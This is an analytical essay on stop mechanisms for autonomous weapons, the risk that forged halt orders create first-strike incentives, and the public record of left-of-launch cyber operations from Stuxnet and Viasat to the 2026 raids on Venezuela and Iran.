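# Disabling an Adversary's Forces at the Start of a War: Stop Mechanisms and the Incentive to Strike First

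## Stop mechanisms, first strikes and crisis stability

Armed forces that run on software need a way to stop their own weapons after sending them out. A *halt channel* is the communication path and onboard logic by which a commander orders deployed weapons to stop, stand down or return. An enemy who learned to imitate that order could send a *forged halt*, which the weapons would obey as if it were genuine. This might disarm much of a force in the first minutes of a war without firing at it. Cold War strategists worried that vulnerable nuclear forces would tempt states to attack early, and halt channels raise the same worry for automated forces of any kind.

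Suppose two states, Blue and Red, are in a dispute over an island. Each has a few thousand armed drones, robot boats and cruise missiles on patrol or on alert, with only a few crewed ships and aircraft behind them. Blue's intelligence service believes it can make Red's drones land by sending them an order. It also suspects, from a few odd entries in Blue's network logs, that Red can do the same to Blue. Neither government can test its method without revealing it. On the third day Red's fleet puts to sea, and Blue's defence minister has to advise the cabinet. If Blue waits and Red acts first, Blue's drones may be forced to land while Red's missiles come in. If Blue acts now, it may start a war that Red never intended. An hour later, Red's defence minister faces much the same choice.

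The case is invented, but governments are already organising forces of roughly this kind. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on a US plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The memo, dated 30 November 2026, requires the new command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorise the command.

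### What a halt channel is for

The most obvious reason to want a stop mechanism is that weapons can malfunction. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, so a fault can develop with nobody at the controls. The Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, listed possible causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time included human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) found a similar list in the current version. Commanders want a stop mechanism partly in case an enemy hacks the weapons, but the mechanism also gives the enemy another way to hack them.

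A local unit acting alone or an insider with the right password, for example, may also launch weapons without authority. If the weapons take two hours to reach their targets, a halt channel gives the government two hours to stop them.

Then there are ceasefires. Some munitions can circle an area for a long time looking for something to hit, and they may outlast the decision to use them. If two governments agree to stop fighting at noon, a munition still hunting at one o'clock can wreck the agreement. The ordinary land mine is the old example of a weapon that no ceasefire reaches. (Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines.)

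Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new directive's clearest line on stopping is under "Governable", one of five ethical principles for military AI. Designers must give the Pentagon's AI capabilities "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive also requires controls with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off, or get further input from an operator before continuing. Designers must also add anti-tamper mechanisms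 and cybersecurity, in keeping with the damage that could result from an unintended attack or interference by an unauthorized party.

None of this requires every weapon to carry a radio-operated off switch. A timer that ends an attack after twenty minutes partly satisfies the clause on time and area, and it needs no message that an enemy could forge. It is harder to use a timer to deactivate a system that is already deployed and misbehaving. If the weapon is out of its operator's reach, somebody has to send it an order, which requires a halt channel.

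Dozens of states have endorsed a similar commitment in the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

The American wording may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year after that. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no revision appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest public version.

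The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require autonomous weapons to have "methods for intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This would come closer to a legal duty to fit a stop mechanism than anything in the directive. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

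### Always and never

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to warn against a hasty rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's summary of what the directive ensures, including that weapons "allow for termination" and are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". Both requirements are sensible, but meeting one makes it harder to meet the other.

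In *Guarding the Guardians*, a 1992 book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver called the nuclear version of this problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a proper order and never to work otherwise. Many measures that help with one goal hurt the other. A permissive action link, which is a coded lock on a warhead, keeps a rogue crew from arming it but also stops a loyal crew if the code fails to arrive.

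A halt channel extends "never" past launch by letting the commander withdraw permission from a weapon already on its way, which a lock on the ground cannot do. But it weakens "always", because a properly ordered attack can now also fail if the weapons receive a stop order and accept it as valid.

The size of that drawback depends on the designers' choices. Software on the weapon has to accept or reject each stop order, and it can err by obeying a forged order or ignoring a genuine one. Stricter checks make forgery harder, but they also make a genuine order more likely to fail, especially when enemy jamming lets only parts of the message through. Good cryptography greatly reduces this trade-off, though it offers little protection against a stolen key or a traitor in the headquarters. Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it carries on, a commander cut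 off by jamming cannot stop it, but if it stops, the enemy can halt it by jamming alone, without forging an order.

The two risks also differ in how their losses are distributed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Blue fields 5,000 drones and that one in a thousand will go badly wrong during a campaign. A perfect halt channel would stop all five rogue drones, but suppose it also gives Red a 1 per cent chance of stopping the whole fleet. Blue's expected loss from Red using the channel is 50 drones, but this reflects a 99 per cent chance of losing none and a 1 per cent chance of losing all 5,000 at a time Red chooses. Blue can't decide whether to install the channel from these figures alone, since one rogue drone over the wrong city could matter more than a grounded squadron. They do show why a general might accept regular accidents rather than a small chance of losing the whole fleet at once.

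One paragraph of the June memorandum contains both halves of the dilemma. Military AI has to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The paragraph also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that American forces depend on. The government must therefore be the only one able to stop the system. That is the right aim, but it requires a perfect halt channel, and the memorandum leaves open how to build one. A supplier able to switch a system off is another threat to a commander's need for it to "always" work when ordered. The mention of companies probably reflects the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI developer Anthropic earlier in the year. Liang recounts that the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use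 of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, is fairly relaxed about the new rewrite. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says this is because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That is reassuring about weapons that go out of control, but less so about stop mechanisms. A weapon that shuts down in mid-battle is unreliable too, so an officer who fears a shutdown more than a loss of control could ask in good faith for a weaker stop mechanism.

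### Striking first, and the reasons for it

A *first strike* is an opening attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent or severely limit the victim's reply. Red carries out a first strike if it uses a forged halt to land Blue's drones and then bombs them on the ground. Shelling a border post to start the war would not be a first strike, even though it came first, because it would leave Blue's drones flying.

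The next two terms describe why an attacker strikes now. *Preemption* means attacking because the other side seems about to attack. For example, Red sees Blue loading missiles, concludes that it has a few hours, and sends the forged halt tonight. *Preventive war* means attacking now because the other side is likely to be stronger later. In this case, Blue isn't loading missiles, but it will have twice as many drones in two years, so Red prefers to fight this year. Blue can calm a Red government that fears an imminent attack by unloading the missiles, but nothing Blue does this week will satisfy one that objects to its growth.

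A state has *second-strike capability* when it can be sure of retaliating after absorbing an attack. Blue would have it if, for instance, it kept enough submarines at sea with missiles that no order from shore could stop. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains enough from attacking first to make attack attractive. Second-strike capability does not guarantee crisis stability, though people often assume it does. Suppose Blue could still fire 200 missiles after Red's best forged stop order, but could fire 2,000 if it went first. Blue could retaliate, but it would still have a reason to strike first. A state's *first-strike advantage* is the difference between its prospects if it strikes first and its prospects if the enemy does. How large that advantage must be to make attack worthwhile depends on, among other things, how likely peace is if both sides wait.

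*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) uses the related term "strategic stability" for a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. It argues that newer technologies are weakening this stability, partly because they may give attackers a non-nuclear way to destroy a nuclear force. In the past, strategists generally assumed that only nuclear weapons could do this, and that anyone who used them could expect nuclear weapons in reply. An attacker with cyber or conventional means might now calculate that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its arsenal. A forged halt is an extreme case because it need not kill anybody, and Blue's cabinet would have to decide whether to bomb Red for making some drones land.

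### Four premises

The argument that halt channels endanger peace runs as follows.

1. An enemy can disable a large part of a modern force at the outset of a war by forging or corrupting its stop orders.
2. This works better for whichever side moves first.
3. Leaders see that difference, or believe they see it, and act on it.
4. States respond by removing or weakening their stop mechanisms.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, halt channels make crises more dangerous. If premise 4 also holds, that danger causes states to lose the channels and their protection against malfunction, unauthorized launch and a broken ceasefire. Each premise needs separate evidence, because some can be true while others are false.

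Premise 1 is a claim about capability. Trinkunas and Lin write that cyber operations could "at least in principle" cut nuclear forces off from the people who command them. The qualifier is fair, because an intruder who can read a network is still some way from being able to stop a few thousand weapons at a chosen time.

Premise 2 is a much stronger claim. Suppose Blue could still forge a halt whatever Red did in its opening attack. Blue could then absorb the attack and ground Red's drones afterwards, so it would gain little by going first. Both sides would be vulnerable, but neither would be in a hurry to strike. Premise 2 holds only if the first strike weakens the victim's ability to respond in kind, or if the attacker can exploit the pause before the victim recovers. A halt channel may well meet one of those conditions, but we can't conclude that from its existence alone.

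Premise 3 concerns what leaders do, and a mistaken belief can be enough to make them act. Blue's fear in the island case rests on some odd log entries and could be quite mistaken. Trinkunas and Lin expect new technologies to shorten the time for decisions, encourage misperception and in some cases make leaders overconfident, all of which would support the premise. But they also note that the use of drones, cyber operations and hypersonic missiles in Ukraine had not so far contributed to nuclear escalation, and they cite the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who doubts that such technologies will outweigh politics as a cause of nuclear war. The Ukrainian evidence is useful but limited, because it concerns escalation to nuclear use within a war already under way rather than the decision to start one.

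Premise 4 has a nuclear parallel. A government that thinks its nuclear forces have become vulnerable may adopt what Trinkunas and Lin call a "lean forward" posture, for example by lowering its threshold for nuclear use or planning to launch on warning of an attack. Removing a halt channel would similarly protect the force by giving up a margin of safety. But governments can also pay to secure the channel, and Trinkunas and Lin say better cybersecurity could help steady a crisis because it lets leaders convey their intent reliably to forces in the field. The Senate committee's draft also weighs against premise 4, because it would require a means of termination.

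Weapons without a working stop would not prove the premise either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a Russian munition, the V2U, that reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator's control, even where radio control is impossible. A recall order sent by radio would be unlikely to reach it there. Jamming is reason enough to build such a weapon, even if Russia never feared a forged halt order.

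## Disabling weapons before they are used: left-of-launch operations and their record

States have tried for years to disable each other's weapons before use, and enough of these attempts have become public to test premise 1. Missile-defence planners call them *left-of-launch* operations. The phrase comes from a timeline that runs from left to right, with the missile's launch in the middle. Interceptors work to the right of that point. Left-of-launch operations include anything an attacker might do before launch to keep the missile in its launcher or make it fail in flight, from bombing the launcher to corrupting a computer.

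People use "left of launch" for at least four activities, and some of them give a state far more reason to act quickly than others. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an operation is.

*Sabotage of production* puts faults into weapons, or wrecks the plant that makes them, long before anyone might fire them. The best-known example, the Stuxnet worm, targeted uranium enrichment rather than missiles. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, and it damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. An early version seems to have got in four years before the Iranian authorities identified the breach in 2010, according to *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Because this kind of sabotage can go on for years, the attacker has little reason to hurry and the victim has no particular date on which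 to fear an attack.

*Interference with tests* makes trial launches fail. Engineers learn less from each launch and may spend months looking for a design fault that isn't there. Their generals also come to doubt missiles of the same type already in service.

*Disruption of launch control* happens in a crisis, when the missiles are ready and leaders are deciding whether to use them. The attacker tries to block the order to fire, or to keep the launch equipment from carrying it out, and has to succeed before the order goes through.

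*Blinding or silencing forces as a war opens* means attacking their radars, radios, satellite links and power supplies after the attacker has decided to fight, usually just before the bombing starts.

A forged halt command could disrupt launch control in a crisis or disable a force at the start of a war. Unlike most left-of-launch methods, it would also work on weapons already in the air.

### North Korea's missiles and American doctrine

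In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to intensify cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, with the aim of spoiling test launches just after ignition. The most suggestive evidence was the record of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile that failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016.

Bad engineering could explain so many failures. North Korea had adapted the Musudan from an old Soviet submarine missile, had never flown it before that year, and sometimes tried again within days of a failure. CSIS writes that analysts believe the United States did attack the programme, but that no concrete evidence links the failed tests to American action. North Korea's later progress also counts against a lasting effect, since in 2017 it switched to a different engine and flew its first intercontinental missiles.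 If sabotage did ruin the Musudan, it may have delayed the missile programme by a year or so, or simply pushed the engineers towards a better design.

American interest in left-of-launch operations is much better documented than their results. In November 2014 the heads of the Army and the Navy, Ray Odierno and Jonathan Greenert, told the defense secretary in a memo that the country's missile-defense strategy was unsustainable. They wanted more emphasis on left-of-launch and other non-kinetic means, which disable a target without blowing it up. Cost was a large part of their complaint, since an interceptor usually costs more than the missile it stops.

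The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review made this official, listing "attack operations" to defeat missiles before launch if deterrence failed, alongside interceptors and passive measures such as dispersing forces. Although the condition suggests that these operations are meant for war rather than a crisis, a government that expects an attack within hours may decide that deterrence has failed before anyone has fired.

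In his missile-defence order of 27 January 2025, which began the project now called Golden Dome, President Trump directed the Pentagon to plan for defeating missiles "prior to launch" as well as in the first minutes of flight. The 2019 review had relied on nuclear deterrence to counter the large Russian and Chinese arsenals. The 2025 order also covers threats from "peer" adversaries, although it doesn't specify whose missiles the Pentagon should stop before launch. Because the order also guarantees America's own second-strike capability, officials in Moscow and Beijing may reasonably wonder whether Washington wants them to keep the same capability.

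Cyber policy has moved in the same direction. In 2018 the military gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). In March 2026 the White House published a national cyber strategy that prioritizes disrupting adversaries before they can act. The Royal United Services Institute's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* calls this a major departure. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes it as a continuation of the policy of constant contact with adversaries that Cyber Command has followed since 2018, which fits the history better. The strategy also uses "pre-emptive" more loosely than the military sense of the word, since much of the disruption is meant to stop hackers, whether or not they are about to start a war.

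In early September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* described officials' preview of the Pentagon's first cyber strategy since 2023. Under the strategy, planners would routinely prepare tools for disrupting enemy communications and computers alongside air strikes. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the strategy by early December, so it is unclear whether the final text addresses disabling missiles before launch.

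### Iran before 2026

The most ambitious known plan for opening a war this way was Nitro Zeus, which the New York Times described in February 2016. The United States would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy over its nuclear programme failed and war followed. Thousands of military and intelligence personnel worked on the plan, and the preparations included placing electronic implants in Iranian networks in peacetime. The Obama administration shelved it after the nuclear agreement of 2015. This account rests on press reporting and the documentary *Zero Days*, in which former officials spoke anonymously. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of Iran's defence the plan would have disabled, or for how long.

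A smaller operation did go ahead in June 2019. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off, citing an estimate that 150 people would die. Press reports over the following days said that at about the same time Cyber Command had attacked the computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to control rocket and missile launches. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* instead describes the reported target as Iranian intelligence. The New York Times wrote in August that the attack had wiped a database the Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and that Iran was still trying to recover the data. There may have been more than one target. The Pentagon declined to comment, and an Iranian minister denied that any attack had succeeded.

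Even if the June operation reached missile-control computers, it did not stop Iran from firing more than a dozen ballistic missiles on 8 January 2020 at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Either the Guard had repaired its systems within seven months or the attack had never affected those launchers. We also do not know whether the attack would have stopped a salvo in June, because Iran is not known to have tried to fire one that week.

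### The satellite network that failed on invasion day

Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat is much better documented, partly because Viasat had to explain the outage to its customers. Early on 24 February 2022, as the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network lost their connection. The network's users included Ukraine's armed forces, households across Europe and a German wind-turbine company, which lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. Viasat confirmed the attack, and the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May.

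Viasat stabilised the core network within days, but many modems no longer worked, and by the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The military effect is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the army had relied mainly on land lines, with the satellite link as a backup. Ukrainian commanders could still give orders, and their forces held Kyiv.

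The attack was well timed, but its results were disappointing, and American officials disagreed about why Russian cyber operations had achieved less than they expected. Demarest (2022), in *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says*, quotes the White House official Anne Neuberger, who listed theories ranging from American deterrence to Ukrainian preparation, along with the view that "we don't quite know". General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, gave some credit to a team that his command had sent to Ukraine in December 2021 to search its networks for intruders. He called the team's presence a contributing factor but not the key reason. His claim is more believable because he was modest about the work of his own command.

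### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly described the non-kinetic part of the operation. He said that as the helicopters neared the coast at 100 feet, US forces began "layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies (Breaking Defense, 2026). Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas.

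Many people took this to mean that hackers had cut the power, but the evidence is mixed. An infrastructure-security expert told Axios, for *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), that the lights had gone out only in areas where the operation took place, which suggests a deliberate outage rather than one of Venezuela's ordinary blackouts. Cyber Command said it was "proud to support" the raid but did not claim responsibility for the blackout. CyberScoop found signs of physical damage at substations that could explain the outage without any hacking. RUSI also points to graphite bombs, which short-circuit power equipment, and to Growler aircraft, which can jam radar.

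Venezuela was also an easy target. One dam supplies roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its electricity, and a 2019 blackout, which most experts blamed on decay, cut power to at least 18 states. RUSI adds that outsiders do not know how many of the country's Russian and Chinese air-defence systems worked. If half the radars were already broken, the Americans may have needed to disable very little.

Parts of Caracas lost power, and officials have confirmed that cyber and space forces took part. They have not said which systems those forces disabled or for how long, though the raiders needed the disruption to last only a few hours. RUSI concludes that jamming or bombing could have dealt with the air defences even if the power had stayed on. That seems right, so the year's most famous cyber operation may not have been essential to the raid.

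### Iran, 28 February 2026

Eight weeks later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and this time officials gave a more detailed account. The main source is the transcript of a Pentagon briefing on 2 March, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers", disrupting Iran's ability to "see, communicate and respond". More than 100 aircraft then attacked in a single wave, and within 24 hours the campaign had struck more than 1,000 targets, including command centres and ballistic-missile sites.

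Caine did not name the systems that went down. Breaking Defense's *How US military space operators are likely aiding the fight in Iran* (2026) reported that commanders offered praise but few details, while outside experts thought that jamming or spoofing of satellite communications was likely. Charles Galbreath, a space specialist at the Mitchell Institute, similarly suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* that US forces would have wanted to scramble Iran's satellite links to confuse its command and control. These are sensible but unconfirmed inferences by people who know the equipment.

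The briefing also included reason to discount its strongest claim, Caine's statement that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". A few minutes later he reported that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles in the 57 hours since the war began, and that attack drones remained a persistent threat. Hegseth confirmed four American deaths.

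Iran could still respond on a large scale after a surprise attack by the world's strongest air force, with cyber and space forces in the lead. The disruption may well have made the response smaller or less coordinated, because missile crews who cannot talk to headquarters find it hard to fire together. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, such as how many launches Iran ordered and how many of those never happened. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effects of disruption from those of bombing, since a launcher that never fired might not have received its orders or might have been destroyed.

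The opening attack did not stop Iran from firing back. Whether it severely limited Iran's response depends on how much Iran would have fired otherwise.

### Deterrence and the case for disabling

Critics of left-of-launch operations begin with the premise that a threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the weapons to work. An enemy that believes Red's leaders are willing to fire may still attack if it also believes that their missiles will not launch.

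Interceptors raise the same worry, but cyber methods might tempt an attacker more because they can offer a better chance of avoiding every hit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Red has 40 missiles and Blue has a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each one, independently of the others. On average four missiles get through, and Blue has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of avoiding every hit. Now suppose that Blue relies on access to Red's launch-control system, with a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 40 missiles and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none. On average four missiles still get through, but Blue now has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding every hit. The 10 per cent risk of facing all 40 missiles would deter a cautious government, but a desperate or overconfident one might accept it.

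Secrecy makes this worse. If Blue tells Red about its way in, Red will look for it and close it, so Blue keeps quiet. Red keeps pressing its claim to the island, trusting missiles that no longer protect it, while Blue now privately prefers war to another concession. Red might have backed down had it known. In this case, Red's ignorance leads to war, even if neither side fears that the other is about to strike.

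Preparing these operations also causes trouble. Blue may have to get into Red's networks years ahead to have anything it can use in a crisis, as the planners of Nitro Zeus did. If Red finds an implant, it can't easily tell whether Blue is spying, preparing in case there is a war someday, or planning to start one next month.

CSIS is more worried about what follows when the victim does suspect something. Leaders who doubt their second-strike capability may build more missiles and more types of launcher, which rivals may read as aggression. They may instead fire early for fear of losing the chance. CSIS says the mere existence of such attacks can create enough doubt to trigger escalation.

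The claim about arms building is plausible. The claim about firing early holds only if a leader thinks the missiles work today but may not work tomorrow, which creates the pressure to "use it or lose it." A leader who thinks the missiles are already compromised has little to gain by firing them, since they may not work. A leader who has just discovered an intrusion might believe the missiles still work but may soon fail, but might equally decide to repair the system, disperse the launchers or give local commanders more authority.

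North Korea has done something like the last of these. A law it adopted in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces. Critics predicted this kind of reaction, which is dangerous because a false alarm about headquarters could start a nuclear war. But South Korea had for years openly planned to kill the North's leadership with missiles and special forces, and fear of those plans would be enough to explain the law without any worry about hackers.

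Supporters of these operations reply that disabling a weapon saves lives and gains time. Otto reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, argued in a speech on 22 September 2026 that denying data to an enemy at the start of a fight will keep American troops safer, and that cyber operations give leaders something to try before they resort to force. Sutton added that commanders now ask for far more cyber operations than the military can supply.

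June 2019 is the best evidence for the second half of that reply. A president who had been close to bombing Iran chose an attack that, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody, and the crisis passed. Stuxnet probably gave negotiators some time too, and they reached an agreement a few years later. In Caracas and in the war on Iran, by contrast, disabling the enemy accompanied the bombing and helped the attackers carry it out. It may have saved American aircrews, but it gave nobody time to negotiate and didn't spare the Iranians whom the bombs then hit. Disabling an enemy can calm a crisis when it replaces an air strike, but it can make a strike easier to order when it makes the strike safer for the attacker. Sutton's speech treats these as two uses of one tool and misses that they can have opposite effects.

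### Did the means lead to the decision?

To support the argument about first strikes, there would have to be cases in which a government attacked because it could disable the enemy, or because it feared that the enemy would disable it first. Proof that disabling works is not enough, and none of the public cases looks like such an attack.

Caine said the attack on Iran followed months, and in some cases years, of planning and then a 30-day build-up of ships, aircraft and troops. Trump gave the final order, with the words "No aborts", at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the attack began about nine and a half hours later. Hegseth gave political and strategic reasons that amounted mostly to an argument for preventive war. He argued that Iran was stalling in talks and building up missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" for its nuclear ambitions.

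Even the timing of the daylight strike seems to have had little to do with cyber operations. Caine said that an Israeli "trigger event" determined it. He did not say what the event was, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the opening attack hit a compound where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting senior advisers. A chance to kill a country's leaders while they are together is a powerful reason to strike first, and it would have existed without any cyber operation.

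The Venezuela raid looks similar. It followed months of military build-up and the seizure of oil tankers, and RUSI sees access to Venezuelan oil as a main objective. Russia had massed troops around Ukraine for months before its attack on Viasat. All three attackers had already decided on a war or raid and used disabling operations to make it go better.

This sequence does not rule out that the available cyber capabilities influenced the decision to fight. Leaders knew roughly what their cyber forces could do when they made that decision, and the prospect of blinding radars may have made it easier. In April, the opening remarks to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described both of these American operations, along with the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, as a turning point in which planners had integrated cyber effects into the joint force. DefenseScoop reported that the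 Pentagon had set up a new team to do this integration. If every plan presented to a president includes such effects, it will become harder to tell what he would have done without them.

The United States, though, would probably have acted the same way against Venezuela and Iran without such a capability. It could have jammed or bombed its way through both countries' defences, at somewhat greater risk to its crews. Nitro Zeus is also weak evidence against the idea that having a capability tempts a state to use it, because the Obama administration spent years preparing the operation and then signed an agreement with Iran.

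The bigger weakness of the record is that the sides were so unequal. Neither Iran nor Venezuela had any known means of disabling the American force in return, so Washington had no reason to fear being disabled first. In the island case both sides have that fear, and no public episode resembles it. The record is also selective, because wars become public, while a crisis in which a government considered disabling its rival and decided against it may stay secret for 50 years. War games are better suited to the question than these few cases because their designers can vary the capability while holding the crisis fixed.

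### Forged halts

No public case described here involved a forged halt. The reports speak of wiped data, jammed signals, lost power and dead modems.

The Viasat attack comes closest in mechanism to a forged halt, which would also arrive as an apparently legitimate command. According to Viasat's own account, the intruders used legitimate management commands to reach many modems at once and make them unusable. However, the modems were communications equipment, and the commands damaged them instead of telling them to stand down.

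Two partial examples of a forged halt involve drones. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer claimed that false navigation signals had tricked it into landing. American officials blamed a malfunction. If the engineer was right, the drone misjudged its position rather than accepting an order to stop. Several companies also sell equipment that takes over small commercial drones and makes them land. Using it on a drone carrying a grenade arguably does count as a forged halt, but the equipment works on one or a few drones at short range, not a fleet, and only on models whose controls its manufacturer has studied.

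A government that had succeeded on a larger scale could be keeping it secret so that it can use the method again. The lack of known cases may also be because few weapons have had a stop order to forge. Iran's ballistic missiles and the Musudan have no publicly known recall order, and large forces of networked drones that would obey one are only now coming into service. The record gives premise 1 limited support for satellite links, power supplies and probably radars, which attackers have disabled briefly and in part. The premise remains untested for stop orders.

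## How a halt channel differs from other military targets

There is no public case of an enemy stopping a large force by using that force's own stop order, so the best way to judge the danger is to compare a forged halt with methods that armed forces already use. Suppose Red wants to neutralise 1,000 of Blue's armed drones in the first hour of a war over the island. It can destroy them one by one, cut their communications, or send a forged halt.

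### Bombs, jamming and forged orders

To destroy the drones, Red has to find each one, aim a weapon at it and get that weapon past Blue's defences. Blue will know at once that it is under attack. The loss is permanent, although Blue may build replacements. What Blue's drones are set to do when they lose contact hardly matters here, because a destroyed drone can't do anything and one that Red misses still receives its orders.

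Cutting the drones' communications usually takes less effort. Red doesn't have to find every drone if it can jam the area they fly in or shut down a network they share. In two examples from the war in Ukraine in 2026, the network was shut down by people with legitimate control of it, not by an enemy who had broken in.

The first hit Russian troops. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was never officially sold in Russia, but Russian soldiers had been getting terminals through third countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the lines. Kyiv and SpaceX responded with a whitelist of approved terminals, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off those not registered in Ukraine. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) says this worsened Russian communications. The Insider's *No connection*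 reports that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. The cutoff probably helped, though we can't tell from the timing alone how much. Russian units soon began looking for substitutes. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* describes soldiers' public appeals for radio equipment and talk of switching to Chinese satellites, which would take time.

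The second affected Ukraine, whose military command reported on 14 October that drones carrying terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connections above 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again a day later. A Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), cites a defence ministry source who put the limit at 160 on 15 October, so the sequence is uncertain. At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian refineries. Officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, but a senior US official denied that the president had requested it.

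One decision in Washington disrupted Ukrainian strike missions and slowed the drones that intercept Russian ones. Ukrainian officials spent two days calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out why. The victim of such a cut can see that its links are down, but it may not know whether someone cut them or they failed, or who is responsible. The effect lasts until the interference ends or the victim finds another link.

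The effect of cutting a weapon's communications link depends on what the weapon does without it. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets an operator has chosen. Under the directive on autonomous weapons that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023, such a weapon on an unmanned platform could not select new targets if it lost contact, but it could continue against a target the operator had already selected. Jamming might therefore not stop the weapon unless it began before the operator selected a target.

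Ukraine has been moving towards drones that need the link even less, and jamming will achieve less against a force equipped with them. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists "last-mile navigation", in which the drone steers itself over the final stretch, among the tasks AI has improved. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remote-controlled ones. It also reported that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent.

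To forge a halt, Red needs no bombs and little transmitting power, but it does need an order that Blue's drones will accept and a way to get it to them. The drones then land just as they would if a Blue commander had ordered it, so headquarters may suspect a software fault, a careless officer or a traitor before it suspects Red. The nuclear-policy scholar James Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that destroying a sensor or a radio link generally alerts the victim, whereas a well-designed cyberattack can look like a malfunction and leave time for another surprise attack. A government that doubts it could detect a cyberattack may also make the opposite mistake and blame the enemy for an ordinary breakdown, and officers who would otherwise be held responsible have a reason to encourage that belief.

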